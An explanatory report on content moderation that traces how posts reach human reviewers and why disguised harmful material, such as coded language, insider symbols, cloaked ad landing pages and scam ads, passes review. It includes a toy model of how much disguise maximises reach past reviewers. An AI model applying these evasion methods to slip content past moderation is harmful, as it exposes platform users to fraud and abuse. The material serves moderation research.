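# Content Designed to Look Harmless to Human Moderators

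## How does a post reach a human reviewer?

Content moderation means checking what people publish on an online platform against its rules, and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. At large social media companies, software called an automated filter first scores content by how likely it is to break a rule, and settles the clear cases. The doubtful ones go to reviewers (also called moderators or raters), who are paid to judge whether content breaks a rule. This system depends on reviewers being able to tell what a doubtful post is. Disguised content is harmful material that someone has shaped so that reviewers will judge it harmless.

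Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a one-line caption offering something for sale. The platform bans the goods. The intended buyers know from the caption what the goods are, but almost anyone else would take the post for an ordinary advertisement.

### Matching, scoring and the two thresholds

The first check usually compares the upload with material the platform has already judged. Software computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and looks for it in a list of hashes of known violating material. A match can settle the case without a new judgement. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes similar automation for user reports, which acts on identical reports so that reviewers don't have to judge the same thing repeatedly. The sale photograph passes this check because it is new and matching only works on copies.

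Next the automated filter gives the post a score, which is roughly an estimated probability that the post breaks a given rule. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the standard practice as using two thresholds. For example, a platform might remove posts that score above 0.95 and leave up posts that score below 0.30, both without human review. It would send the rest to reviewers, a step known as escalation.

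These thresholds are invented, but any real pair involves a similar tradeoff. If 1,000 posts each score 0.20 and the scores are well calibrated, 200 of those posts break the rule. Releasing them all leaves the 200 violations up. To catch them, the platform would have to lower the bottom threshold and have people read the 800 harmless posts as well.

Platforms can set separate thresholds for each policy and each source of content. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two uses. For content that users have reported, a threshold determines what the software filters out automatically and what it sends to reviewers. There is far too much newly posted content for reviewers to read, so a threshold identifies posts that are clearly harmless enough to skip.

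Lykouris and Weng's reason for sending people the middle band is that a reviewer is most useful where the machine's prediction is most likely to be wrong. If all kinds of post are equally unpredictable, those are the posts closest to the line between keeping and removing. But some kinds of post look safe on average and vary a great deal, so a few are very harmful. A reviewer may do more good there than on a borderline post whose score is reliable. Small sale advertisements are plausibly one such kind. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to how busy the reviewers are that day.

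Lykouris and Weng propose an admission rule that corrects for both problems. Like the practice they criticise, their rule assumes that a reviewer who opens a post observes its true harmfulness. They state this as a modelling assumption, and it is a reasonable simplification for most posts, but it fails for disguised content.

Some newer systems add another machine step, in which a large language model (LLM) checks doubtful cases. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that can read a policy and judge content against it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of LLMs in this work. Running an LLM on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms typically reserve it for cases that smaller models handle badly. LLMs can also summarise long evidence, such as a video transcript, for the reviewer.

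### User reports and the review queue

If the sale post scores 0.20, the filter releases it, and it can reach a reviewer only if somebody reports it. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes Facebook's tool for simulating its review operation, explains that a user report and a flag from the filter each create a "job", a reviewing task for one piece of content. Two users who report the same post at different times can create two jobs, and a report about a whole page may create jobs for the individual posts on it.

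Reporting a post does not guarantee that a person will review it. Meta (2024), which owns Facebook and Instagram, explains that where its technology can analyse a reported item, the technology either acts on the item or leaves it alone, without a reviewer. Reports also depend on someone both understanding the post and objecting to it, and most of the people who understand the sale caption are the seller's customers.

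Escalated and reported items wait in review queues. Facebook sorts these jobs by attributes such as language, region and suspected type of violation, and gives reviewers only the jobs that match their skills. Meta ranks the waiting items by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate a rule. Under the system this replaced, reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, often about trivial or plainly harmless posts.

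*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025), which uses queueing models to look for a better order of review, lists three ranking formulas in current use. The first ranks posts by the probability of a violation, the second by that probability multiplied by recent views, and the third by that probability multiplied by future views. All three use the filter's estimate of that probability, so a disguised post that reaches the queue with a middling score will tend to wait behind more blatant posts with a similar audience.

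### How little people see

Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures for April to June 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Those numbers are now history, but the proportions are worth working out. They come to 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Someone who worked 160 hours a month and spent 30 seconds on each post, with no pauses, would get through 19,200 of them, or about one in 200. (The 30 seconds is only an assumption. Makhijani and colleagues give a range from a few seconds to many minutes.)

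The volume is still about that large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mention hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, but give no count of reviewers.

TikTok publishes recent staffing figures because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to report them. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, gives 3,738 reviewers for the region in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in the October 2024 report. That is one reviewer for roughly 50,000 users. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the same six months, and Social Media Today reports that 94.1% of those removals happened without human review. That leaves about 6 million removals that involved a person. These figures don't include how many posts people looked at and left up, which would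 matter most for disguised content.

Meta is also relying less on human reviewers. By June 2026, AI was doing half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Total staffing figures also don't show how few reviewers cover small languages. Even in 2024, when staffing was higher, TikTok had no reviewers dedicated to Maltese or Irish, six for Estonian, and eight for Croatian who also handled Serbian posts (Euronews, 2024). A post with a caption that depends on local slang may never reach a reviewer who grew up with that slang.

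### Who the reviewers are and what is on their screens

Most large-scale reviewing is contract work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* describes the usual staffing models. Outside vendors handle the high-volume, long-running work on their own premises. The vendor chooses its staff without the platform's involvement and oversees their daily work. In-house contractors, often on terms of six or twelve months, handle new or changing tasks. The platform's own employees investigate a much smaller number of high-risk cases. On sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, unpaid volunteers do much of the reviewing.

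Companies outsource review because of cost and scale, since thousands of items a week are too many for a few employees to read and a vendor can hire reviewers by the hundred. The work often goes abroad. Makhijani and colleagues give a planning example with reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines, and Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta has also used contractors in Kenya.

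Outsourced reviewers see far more cases than employees do, but have less of the context. TSPA gives the example of a reported private message. An off-site vendor may be able to judge the message but have no access to the rest of the inbox, which an investigator would need to recognise a potential child sex offender. The first person to review a disguised post will therefore usually have little information beyond the post itself.

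According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), each reviewer gets a queue of posts to evaluate individually, and sometimes the review consists of "simply looking at a post". The review tool has a standard layout for each type of content, a search function for the rules and training materials, and tooltips that define certain words. According to Meta's account of reviewer training, it also highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, depending on the region. These aids help most with terms that are already on a list, and the tool highlights nothing in the sale post.

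Meta gives reviewers extra background "when necessary", for instance on a slur that some members of the targeted group use about themselves, and a reviewer can pass a hard case to specialists. Both depend on somebody noticing that the case is hard, and a well-disguised post looks easy to judge.

Meta also prefers that reviewers not infer users' intent. It told the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on disputed Meta decisions, that this reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps the process scalable. There is a sensible case for this, since thousands of reviewers guessing at users' intentions would make inconsistent and probably unfair rulings. But it means that a reviewer who finds an advertisement suspicious and can't point to anything wrong in it has no good ground for acting.

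### The verdict and the appeal

The verdict is the reviewer's decision on whether an item breaks a rule. In Facebook's system, the reviewer can mark the item as benign, pass it to another reviewer, or take action such as removing it. Meta uses these decisions to train its filter, so a wrong verdict can affect more than one post. The error may also be hard to explain. In the case before the Oversight Board, Meta could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, because reviewers need not record their reasons beyond classifying the content.

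Users can then appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Outside settlement bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole.

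Appeals also favour disguised content. A user whose harmless post is removed has good reason to appeal, but when a reviewer wrongly clears the sale post, neither the seller nor the buyers do. A third party can sometimes contest the decision, but only after seeing through the disguise. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists "potentially violating content which has been left up" among the disputes that this settlement body accepts.

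### Counting the errors

A violating item that someone or something judges harmless is a miss, or false negative. A harmless item judged violating is a false alarm, or false positive. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, 100 of which break a rule, with these results:

| | Judged violating | Judged harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Really violating | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Really harmless | 15 (false alarms) | 9,885 | 9,900 |
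| Total | 75 | 9,925 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violating items that the platform catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of items judged to violate a rule that actually do, here 60 out of 75, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all items that violate a rule, here 1%. Platforms often calculate prevalence from views instead, so a violating post with a million views counts for more than one nobody opened. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 of every 10,000 views.

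Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is close to useless when violations are this rare. It is 99.45% in the table, but a platform that approved every post would still score 99%, with a recall of zero.

Real figures show the same pattern. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles the rates that platforms reported to the EU for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. Taken at face value, this means its software was almost always right when it flagged something but missed nearly half of what broke the rules. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 for user content and a recall of 0.0015. That recall is so low that it may reflect an unusual way of counting. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the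 data of all eight platforms they examined, and they advise caution with comparisons. The rates also cover only automated moderation, so they do not measure how often human reviewers miss violations.

The headline figure in Meta's newest enforcement report is precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. It was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were false alarms. Users complain about false alarms, but precision doesn't measure how many violating posts a platform misses. A platform could have perfect precision and still miss every disguised post.

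### Escaping the filter and escaping the person

Someone who wants harmful material to stay up may try to get past the software or the reviewer, and each requires different methods. Algospeak is altered wording, such as "unalive" for "kill", meant to escape automated filters while staying clear to people. It can keep a post's score below the lower threshold. If a user reports the post, though, a reviewer will probably understand the wording straight away, so human review can still catch it.

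Evading a human reviewer is different from evading the filter. The sale post could score 0.60, be escalated to a trained reviewer, and still look like only an advertisement to them. If it scored 0.20, it would escape the filter too, and a report from a suspicious user might not change the outcome. This report covers material that escapes the reviewer, whether or not it also escapes the filter. The distinction affects which remedies work. A platform can deal with much algospeak by lowering a threshold and escalating more posts, but sending more disguised posts to reviewers who cannot recognise them mostly produces more wrong decisions.

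## Why can harmful material look harmless to a trained reviewer?

Disguised content has to hide its meaning from the reviewer while staying clear to its audience. The seller in the earlier example needs buyers to understand what the photograph offers. A reviewer who knew what the buyers know and saw what they see would understand the caption too. The disguise therefore depends on a difference in what the reviewer and the audience know or see.

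Harmful material can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the words and symbols its audience knows. People who follow an account also see its profile, older posts and replies, while the reviewer may get a single post. The reviewer may have only seconds to decide, while followers can look for as long as they like. Some sites use cloaking, which means showing reviewers a different page from the one users see. When many accounts work together, a reviewer who judges posts one at a time can't see the pattern. Even with plenty of time and the genuine post, a reviewer who lacks the right knowledge or context can still approve it.

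### Words with a second meaning

Coded language is wording whose harmful meaning only an in-group understands. Political coded language is called a "dog whistle". *Stronger Together* (Wong, 2025) describes it as indirect language that wins support from one group without provoking an opposing one. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "soy", which usually refers to a bean product, but which a particular in-group also uses as an insult for men it considers liberal and therefore effeminate.

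Platforms can't ban a dog whistle like "soy" because it is also an ordinary word, and searching for it doesn't help much either. Kruk and colleagues searched Reddit comments and US Congressional records for more than 1,000 variants of known dog whistles. They found about seven million passages but couldn't tell from the search alone which ones used the term in its coded sense.

A harmful post can look like an ordinary statement and contain no coded words. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how people label ambiguous hate speech, sets four conditions for including such a post. First, it reads as a policy concern, a cultural comment or a factual claim, and a reader who doesn't know the surrounding debate would not flag it on first pass. Second, a member of the targeted group would plausibly think it says or implies something different, and not just take offence more quickly. Third,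 it borrows framing from hostile communities, whose members recognise it. Fourth, it contains no slur, call for harm or direct dehumanisation, so a review tool has almost nothing to highlight.

### How often do outsiders notice?

Kruk and colleagues tested this with 62 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. The workers judged sentences from a set of 100, half of which contained a dog whistle. They correctly identified whether one was present 66.8% of the time, while guessing would have scored about 50%. They did worse at picking the dog whistle from a list of options (49.0%) and at picking its meaning (47.3%).

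The test was easier than real reviewing in some ways. The workers knew they were looking for dog whistles, and the researchers vetted them by checking their answers on ordinary sentences. Reviewers get no such warning, and far fewer than half the posts they see are coded. But crowd workers have no training in a platform's rules, so the result is only indirect evidence about professionals.

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, collected 100 slang expressions that children and young teenagers use online and asked 12 professional moderators with experience on youth platforms to interpret them. The moderators got the basic meaning right 72% of the time. They scored 45% on how the meaning changes with context and 38% on recognising possible harm, the latter barely better than a group of parents. Twenty-four users aged 11 to 14 scored 98%, 96% and 92% on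 the same three measures.

I would not lean on the exact size of that gap, and a reader shouldn't either.

The groups were small. The children explained expressions from screenshots, while the adults filled in an online questionnaire, and children of the same age had helped to establish what the expressions meant. The drop within the moderators' own scores is therefore more informative than the comparison between the groups. Moderators often knew what an expression meant but not when it was an attack.

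People outside a targeted group can judge posts about it too harshly as well as too leniently. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to posts about Asian people, and more often missed harm that members recognised, but they gave higher ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Telling reviewers to be stricter would therefore fix some of these errors and worsen others.

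With training and time, people can do much better. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), two annotators practised on 150 items, then independently checked 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts for indirect or coded expressions. Their agreement on whether a post contained one was 0.852 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but it measures consistency, and two annotators who both missed a code would still agree that the post contained nothing. The posts also included plenty of algospeak, which is meant to be clear to people. The skill also goes out of date, because users replace code words once outsiders recognise them.

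### Symbols that only insiders can read

Images and sounds can also have coded meanings. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes videos that glorify disordered eating through symbols most people would overlook. For instance, pictures of deer and fawns can romanticise frailty and malnourishment, while an outsider sees only a nature clip.

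The main example is a video of an empty bowl. A slow song plays, with lyrics about wanting a perfect body. The on-screen text says "breakfast", and the description has one hashtag, which elsewhere refers to computer modelling. Each element is harmless alone, and a reviewer who checked them one by one against a list of banned terms would find nothing. Someone who knows the hashtag's other meaning can immediately see what they mean together.

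The symbols also change. Images of Korean pop stars had little connection with this material before the early 2020s but are now common in it. Shaveet and colleagues therefore propose a regularly updated collection of examples, which they think needs two kinds of expertise. People with current, first-hand experience of the material, such as those recovering from an eating disorder, can interpret the signals, and clinicians can judge whether the meaning promotes dangerous behaviour. Few reviewers will have either background. The paper is a proposal and doesn't measure how often reviewers miss such videos.

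Recommendation systems probably widen the gap. Shaveet and colleagues cite an estimate that TikTok delivers over 4,000% more of these videos to people with eating disorders than to people without them. The videos thus tend to reach viewers who understand the symbols, many of whom may not want to report them.

### What surrounds the post

A reviewer who knows the vocabulary can still miss harmful material. Mehta and Giunchiglia discuss "let him cook", which players of online games use both to encourage someone who is doing well and to mock someone who is about to lose. Only the messages before and after it show which is meant.

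Harmful material can look harmless when its meaning is split between text and image. The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish Targeting Trans People* concerns a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains "that hang themselves". A person who misses the flag sees a silly joke about curtains instead of a reference to suicide aimed at trans people. Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024) adds that the user's profile said "I am a transphobe". Meta told the Board that the reviewers who left the post up had acted in line with a strict application of its internal guidelines. The Board took this as a sign that the guidelines did not adequately cover how text and image can combine to represent a group.

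A comment may look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't consider the post above it. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) includes a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland of a speaker condemning teenagers for shouting a racist slur at a Black woman. The commenter looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with "all the" monkey emojis. Monkey emojis usually accompany videos of monkeys or lighthearted pranks, but under that video they clearly stood for Black people. Sixty-two people reported the comment. The automated filter took no action because it could not confidently identify the language, which was English, and human review on appeal left the comment up.

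The same decision covers a Brazilian video that used a film scene about the ownership of a monkey to comment on football clubs competing for young Brazilian players. The filter classified the post as harmless, and a routing fault sent it to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta also blamed ambiguous context, incomplete review and misapplied guidance on emojis for the two errors. It removed both posts only after the Board selected the cases.

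*Think Outside the Data* (2025) reports that attempts to match posts with moderators who know the language often fail, because the tools for identifying less-resourced languages are poor. Researchers working on Maghrebi Arabic said that the tools often confuse Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, whose scripts overlap. As a result, a post can go to a moderator who doesn't understand it even when the company employs someone who would.

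### What a disguise costs in readers

Wording that hides a message from moderation can also hide it from the intended readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) model this tradeoff in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They start from the idea that communication relies on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that speaker and listener share. The more heavily a writer alters the wording, the less often an automated filter detects the meaning, but the fewer people understand it.

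Both declines follow an S-shaped curve in the model. For readers, the formula is

U = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − b)))

where U is the share of readers who understand, d is the amount of alteration, a sets how steeply understanding falls, and b is the amount at which exactly half the readers still understand. Light alteration loses hardly anyone. Understanding then drops quickly around b and levels off near zero. Fillies and colleagues call the turning point "majority understandable modulation". Beyond it, further alteration still helps to avoid detection, but most readers can no longer follow. A community with more common ground has a higher b, so its members can cope with heavier alteration.

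To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each one in seven ways and at five levels, from about 10% to 50%, producing 700 items. They then had seven language models classify the items as misinformation and, in a separate task, reconstruct the original words. As alteration increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of language model and alteration type, and reconstruction fell significantly in 33. The S-curve fitted most of the detection results well and the reconstruction results less consistently.

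The main weakness is that the test used language models in place of human readers. A model's failure to reconstruct a word is poor evidence that a teenager would fail too. The test also covered only one topic in one language. The general tradeoff is plausible for people, but the measured turning points are not reliable estimates of human understanding.

The model can be extended to human reviewers with one change. Fillies and colleagues observe that a language model can flag a message without recovering its meaning, whereas human judgement typically requires comprehension. Suppose, then, that a reviewer removes a harmful post whenever they understand it, and that they are as likely to understand it as any other reader. If a share U of readers understand the post, the reviewer clears it with probability 1 − U. The share of readers whom the post can expect to reach with its meaning intact is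 U × (1 − U). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 3, this gives:

| Amount of alteration | Readers who understand | Chance that the reviewer clears it | Expected share reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | 10% |

The expected share can never exceed 25%, because U × (1 − U) is largest when U is one half. A disguise that works equally on everyone therefore serves its author poorly.

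The result changes when the intended audience shares knowledge that the reviewer lacks. Suppose the audience has a turning point of 5 and the reviewer has one of 1. At an alteration of 3, 88% of the audience understand the post and the reviewer has an 88% chance of clearing it. The expected share of the audience that both sees and understands the post rises to about 78%, but this audience may be a tiny part of the platform's users. On this reasoning, disguises aimed at reviewers should suit sellers, recruiters and closed communities better than people who want to persuade the general public.

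An exception is when a large population knows something reviewers don't, as when a whole country understands a reference but the post goes to a reviewer abroad. The calculation also assumes that reviewers will remove any harmful post they understand, but they don't always do so.

### Borrowed appearance

Harmful material can also imitate something familiar and innocent. In 2017, parents and journalists drew attention to YouTube videos that showed popular children's characters in violent, sexual or frightening scenes. Some had reached YouTube Kids, an app for young children that relied heavily on automated selection. To the software, the characters and titles resembled ordinary children's entertainment. The videos needed no coded message to frighten a small child. Adults discovered the problem by watching the videos, and anyone who watched one through would usually have seen it. The case is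 therefore better evidence about automated filters than about reviewers.

People also disguise harmful material as news, because platforms generally allow reporting about violence and terrorism but not propaganda. In 2020 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reported that Islamic State supporters on Facebook had put news branding on propaganda videos. A filter or a hurried reviewer could mistake such a clip for journalism. The researchers found the material by following the accounts that shared it, which gave them more context than a single clip would.

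The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) describes a case from December 2021, when a Croatian Facebook page that called itself a news portal posted an edited version of Disney's "The Pied Piper". The page had more than 50,000 followers. In the edited version, rats take over the Croatian city of Knin and persecute its people. A piper from the village of Čavoglave then leads the rats into a tractor, which disappears, and everyone lives happily ever after.

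The video never mentions Serbs. But Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the 1990s war, and Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in an operation that reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of the singer of a well-known anti-Serb war song. To people who knew this history, the rats stood for Serbs and the happy ending stood for their expulsion. Comments under the video show that viewers made the connection.

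People viewed the video more than 380,000 times and reported it 397 times. Reviewers found no violation about 40 times, and none of them escalated the video to Meta's specialist teams. An automated system then rejected further reports solely because reviewers had already cleared the video several times. The case became public because users appealed to the Board, including one whose account appeared to be in Serbia.

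All the reviewers spoke Croatian, so a language barrier can't explain the result. Carelessness is also unlikely, because even if each decision had an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability of 40 wrong ones in a row would be about 1.5%. The Board concluded that reviewers had read the hate speech policy as requiring an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and discouraged them from guessing about intent. Its own policy staff first decided that the video broke only the spirit of the policy, and later that it broke the letter as well.

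Reviewers apparently thought they needed something explicit to act on, even though viewers could draw the obvious conclusion without it. Some reviewers may also have taken the video for satire, since Croatians had already publicly debated the website behind it and the limits of satire. Either way, teaching them more about Croatian history would probably not have changed many of the verdicts.

Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech* describes the Board's finding that users spread several kinds of antisemitic narrative through a meme of Squidward, a character from a children's cartoon. As in Knin, the cartoon is harmless and widely shared, so a platform can't treat its presence in a post as a warning sign.

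### Coded speech that protects people

A serious objection to helping reviewers decode coded language is that many people use it because they are vulnerable. Wong notes that users may turn to algospeak to discuss sensitive topics, and its vocabulary includes substitutes for words about suicide and sex. Someone looking for support may use the same substitute as someone encouraging self-harm. A good guide to coded language would also help censors as well as platforms. Wong mentions Winnie-the-Pooh, which Chinese internet users have compared to Xi Jinping and which the authorities have censored.

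Outsiders misjudge the language that communities use among themselves. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) warns that moderation models trained on the majority opinion of annotators systematically misclassify in-group language and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. Three corrections applied after annotation did not restore accuracy on disputed posts. The paper concludes that the people who label the examples need to represent the communities concerned.

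The objection is a strong argument against banning coded terms or treating their use as evidence of guilt, but a much weaker one against reviewers understanding them. When the Oversight Board searched for posts with the monkey emoji, it found people using it to dehumanise Black people or to condemn racism, and apparently Black users joking about themselves. A reviewer who doesn't understand those uses will leave up some of the abuse and remove some of the jokes. Publishing a glossary would still be dangerous, so a platform that compiles one has to decide who may see it.

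Hiring reviewers from the affected group would help but would not settle every case. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which examines attitudes to reclaimed language, argues that simple comparisons between insiders and outsiders miss the range of opinion within a community. A gay reviewer may recognise a reclaimed word immediately and still disagree with other gay users about whether a particular stranger should use it.

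## What if the reviewer is shown something different from what users see?

The reviewers in the Knin case at least watched the same video as everyone else. With cloaking, reviewers and users are shown different things. An online advertisement usually consists of a picture and text on the platform and a web page that opens when someone clicks. The platform stores the picture and text, but the advertiser controls the server that hosts the page and can show each visitor something different. A reviewer who follows the link may see an ordinary shop, while a user sees a fraudulent payment form. The reviewer would be right to call the shop page harmless, so better training or more time would not change the verdict.

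Meta (2026) announced lawsuits against scam advertisers, including one that accuses a Vietnam-based advertiser of using cloaking to get past ad review. Meta alleges that the ads offered big discounts on brands such as Longchamp to people who completed a survey, and that those who clicked landed on sites that asked for a credit card number. It says they never received the goods and had unauthorised recurring charges on their cards. Meta refers only to its "ad review system", so it isn't clear whether a person ever looked at the page.

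### Why one check can't settle what users get

A reviewer who follows a link once sees only the page served to them at that moment. The platform wants to know what every user will see at any later time. The reviewer's verdict applies to users only if the page is the same for all visitors and stays the same after the check, and the advertiser controls both conditions.

A platform can't ban every link whose page differs between checks, because pages on many honest sites differ too. Shops change their stock, and news sites change by the minute. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) covers earlier research on how pages vary with a visitor's region and profile, and with the settings of the software that collects them. It then looks at how sites respond to AI agents, programs that browse on someone's behalf. Some sites block the agent, some send it a shorter page or one with extra text, and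 some send it a different page. The last case is closest to what the reviewer of a cloaked ad faces, since a blocked or half-empty page would look odd.

App stores have the same problem, because an app can change its behaviour on instructions from its maker's server long after the store has approved it. In August 2020 Epic Games switched on a direct payment option in the iPhone version of its game *Fortnite*, although Apple's rules required players to pay through Apple. Apple removed the game the same day and said that Epic had enabled a feature Apple had not reviewed or approved. Nobody was defrauded, and Epic announced the change because it wanted to challenge the rule. A developer with something to hide would not announce the change, so the store would have to discover it.

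### When the harm is on another page or in a chat

A reviewer may also see the same item users see, but without the page or conversation that makes it harmful. For example, a clip of a doctor talking about joint pain is ordinary health advice on its own, but it becomes a false endorsement on a page that sells a fake remedy. If the review screen shows only the clip, the reviewer doesn't see the page that provides the evidence.

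The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, a collection of the news agency's reporting on Meta, describes how someone hacked the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Canadian air force and used it to announce that she was now certified in cryptocurrency. Later posts claimed that she had made a fortune and bought land for a dream home. To a stranger, the posts would look like a person sharing good news, but they were fraudulent because someone else was writing them. The recruiter and her friends told Meta this in what she estimates were more than 100 reports. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues fell for the scam before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment, so we can't tell whether a reviewer saw the posts, or saw them together with the reports.

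With investment scams, the decisive part often happens in a private chat. US prosecutors described one in March 2025 in which Facebook and Instagram ads led people into WhatsApp groups. There, people posing as American investment advisers talked them into buying stock at vastly inflated prices. The FBI seized $214 million. Whoever reviewed those ads would have had to judge them without the chats. (Giving reviewers more context is an obvious remedy, but it has costs of its own, which a later section takes up.)

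### Scam advertising on Meta

The most detailed evidence about scam ads comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters began reporting on in November 2025. In one from December 2024, Meta estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. That figure presumably counts views, not separate ads. In another, it put its yearly revenue from these ads at about $7 billion. A broader estimate, which also covered illegal gambling and banned goods, was about $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue.

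Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta has since said it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This is a good record on speed, but the 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many scam ads it missed. The internal estimates may also miss some. If staff based them on a sample of ads they judged, a well-cloaked ad could have passed as honest.

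### Missed, or noticed and left running?

Much of the fraud in those figures came from advertisers whom Meta's own warning systems had already flagged, so the figures are not a good measure of how well scammers disguise their ads. Reuters reports that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If 1,000 advertisers each had an 80% probability of being fraudulent, about 800 would be frauds, and Meta would ban none of them under this rule.

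A high threshold protects honest businesses, since a ban at 80% would also shut out 200 of them. But a platform can pause an ad or ask for documents on weaker evidence than it needs for a ban. Meta charged likely scammers below the threshold more, requiring them to pay a "penalty bid" to win its ad auctions. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

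Meta also chose to tolerate repeated offences. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some large spenders collected more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. AARP, an American organisation for older people, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the limit was 32 automated strikes, so the rule seems to have varied. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

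When Meta's automated filter flagged an ad sold through one of its large Chinese agency partners, Meta kept showing the ad until a person had reviewed it. If staff were busy, that could take days or never happen. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience. Even a scam that the filter had caught, and that a reviewer might well have recognised, could keep running while it waited for review.

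China also offers something close to an experiment. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated Meta team cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and again admitted new agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. Other things changed over the same months, so the team may not account for the whole drop. Still, if perfect disguises had been the main obstacle, extra enforcement probably could not have halved the share in six months.

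User reports are harder to classify. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The reports concerned messages, not ads. The 96% also combines ignored reports with those that a person or an automated system wrongly rejected, so it isn't an error rate for reviewers.

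Some scams stayed up because they broke no rule. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples, and staff concluded that only 23%, about 34 of them, violated company policy. The rest, including fake concert tickets and job ads from false employers, violated the spirit of the policy but not its letter, so a more careful reviewer would have had no more grounds to remove them. Meta initially said the same about the Knin cartoon.

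Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that Chinese firms sell tools that make fraudulent ads look innocuous and hide who placed them. Reuters doesn't estimate how many scam ads rely on such tools, so we can't tell from this evidence how many scam ads would remain if Meta acted on everything it already suspected.

In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, EU regulators say that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting the ads they noticed. The finding is preliminary. Meta "firmly" rejects it, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report.

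### What happens when researchers submit bad ads?

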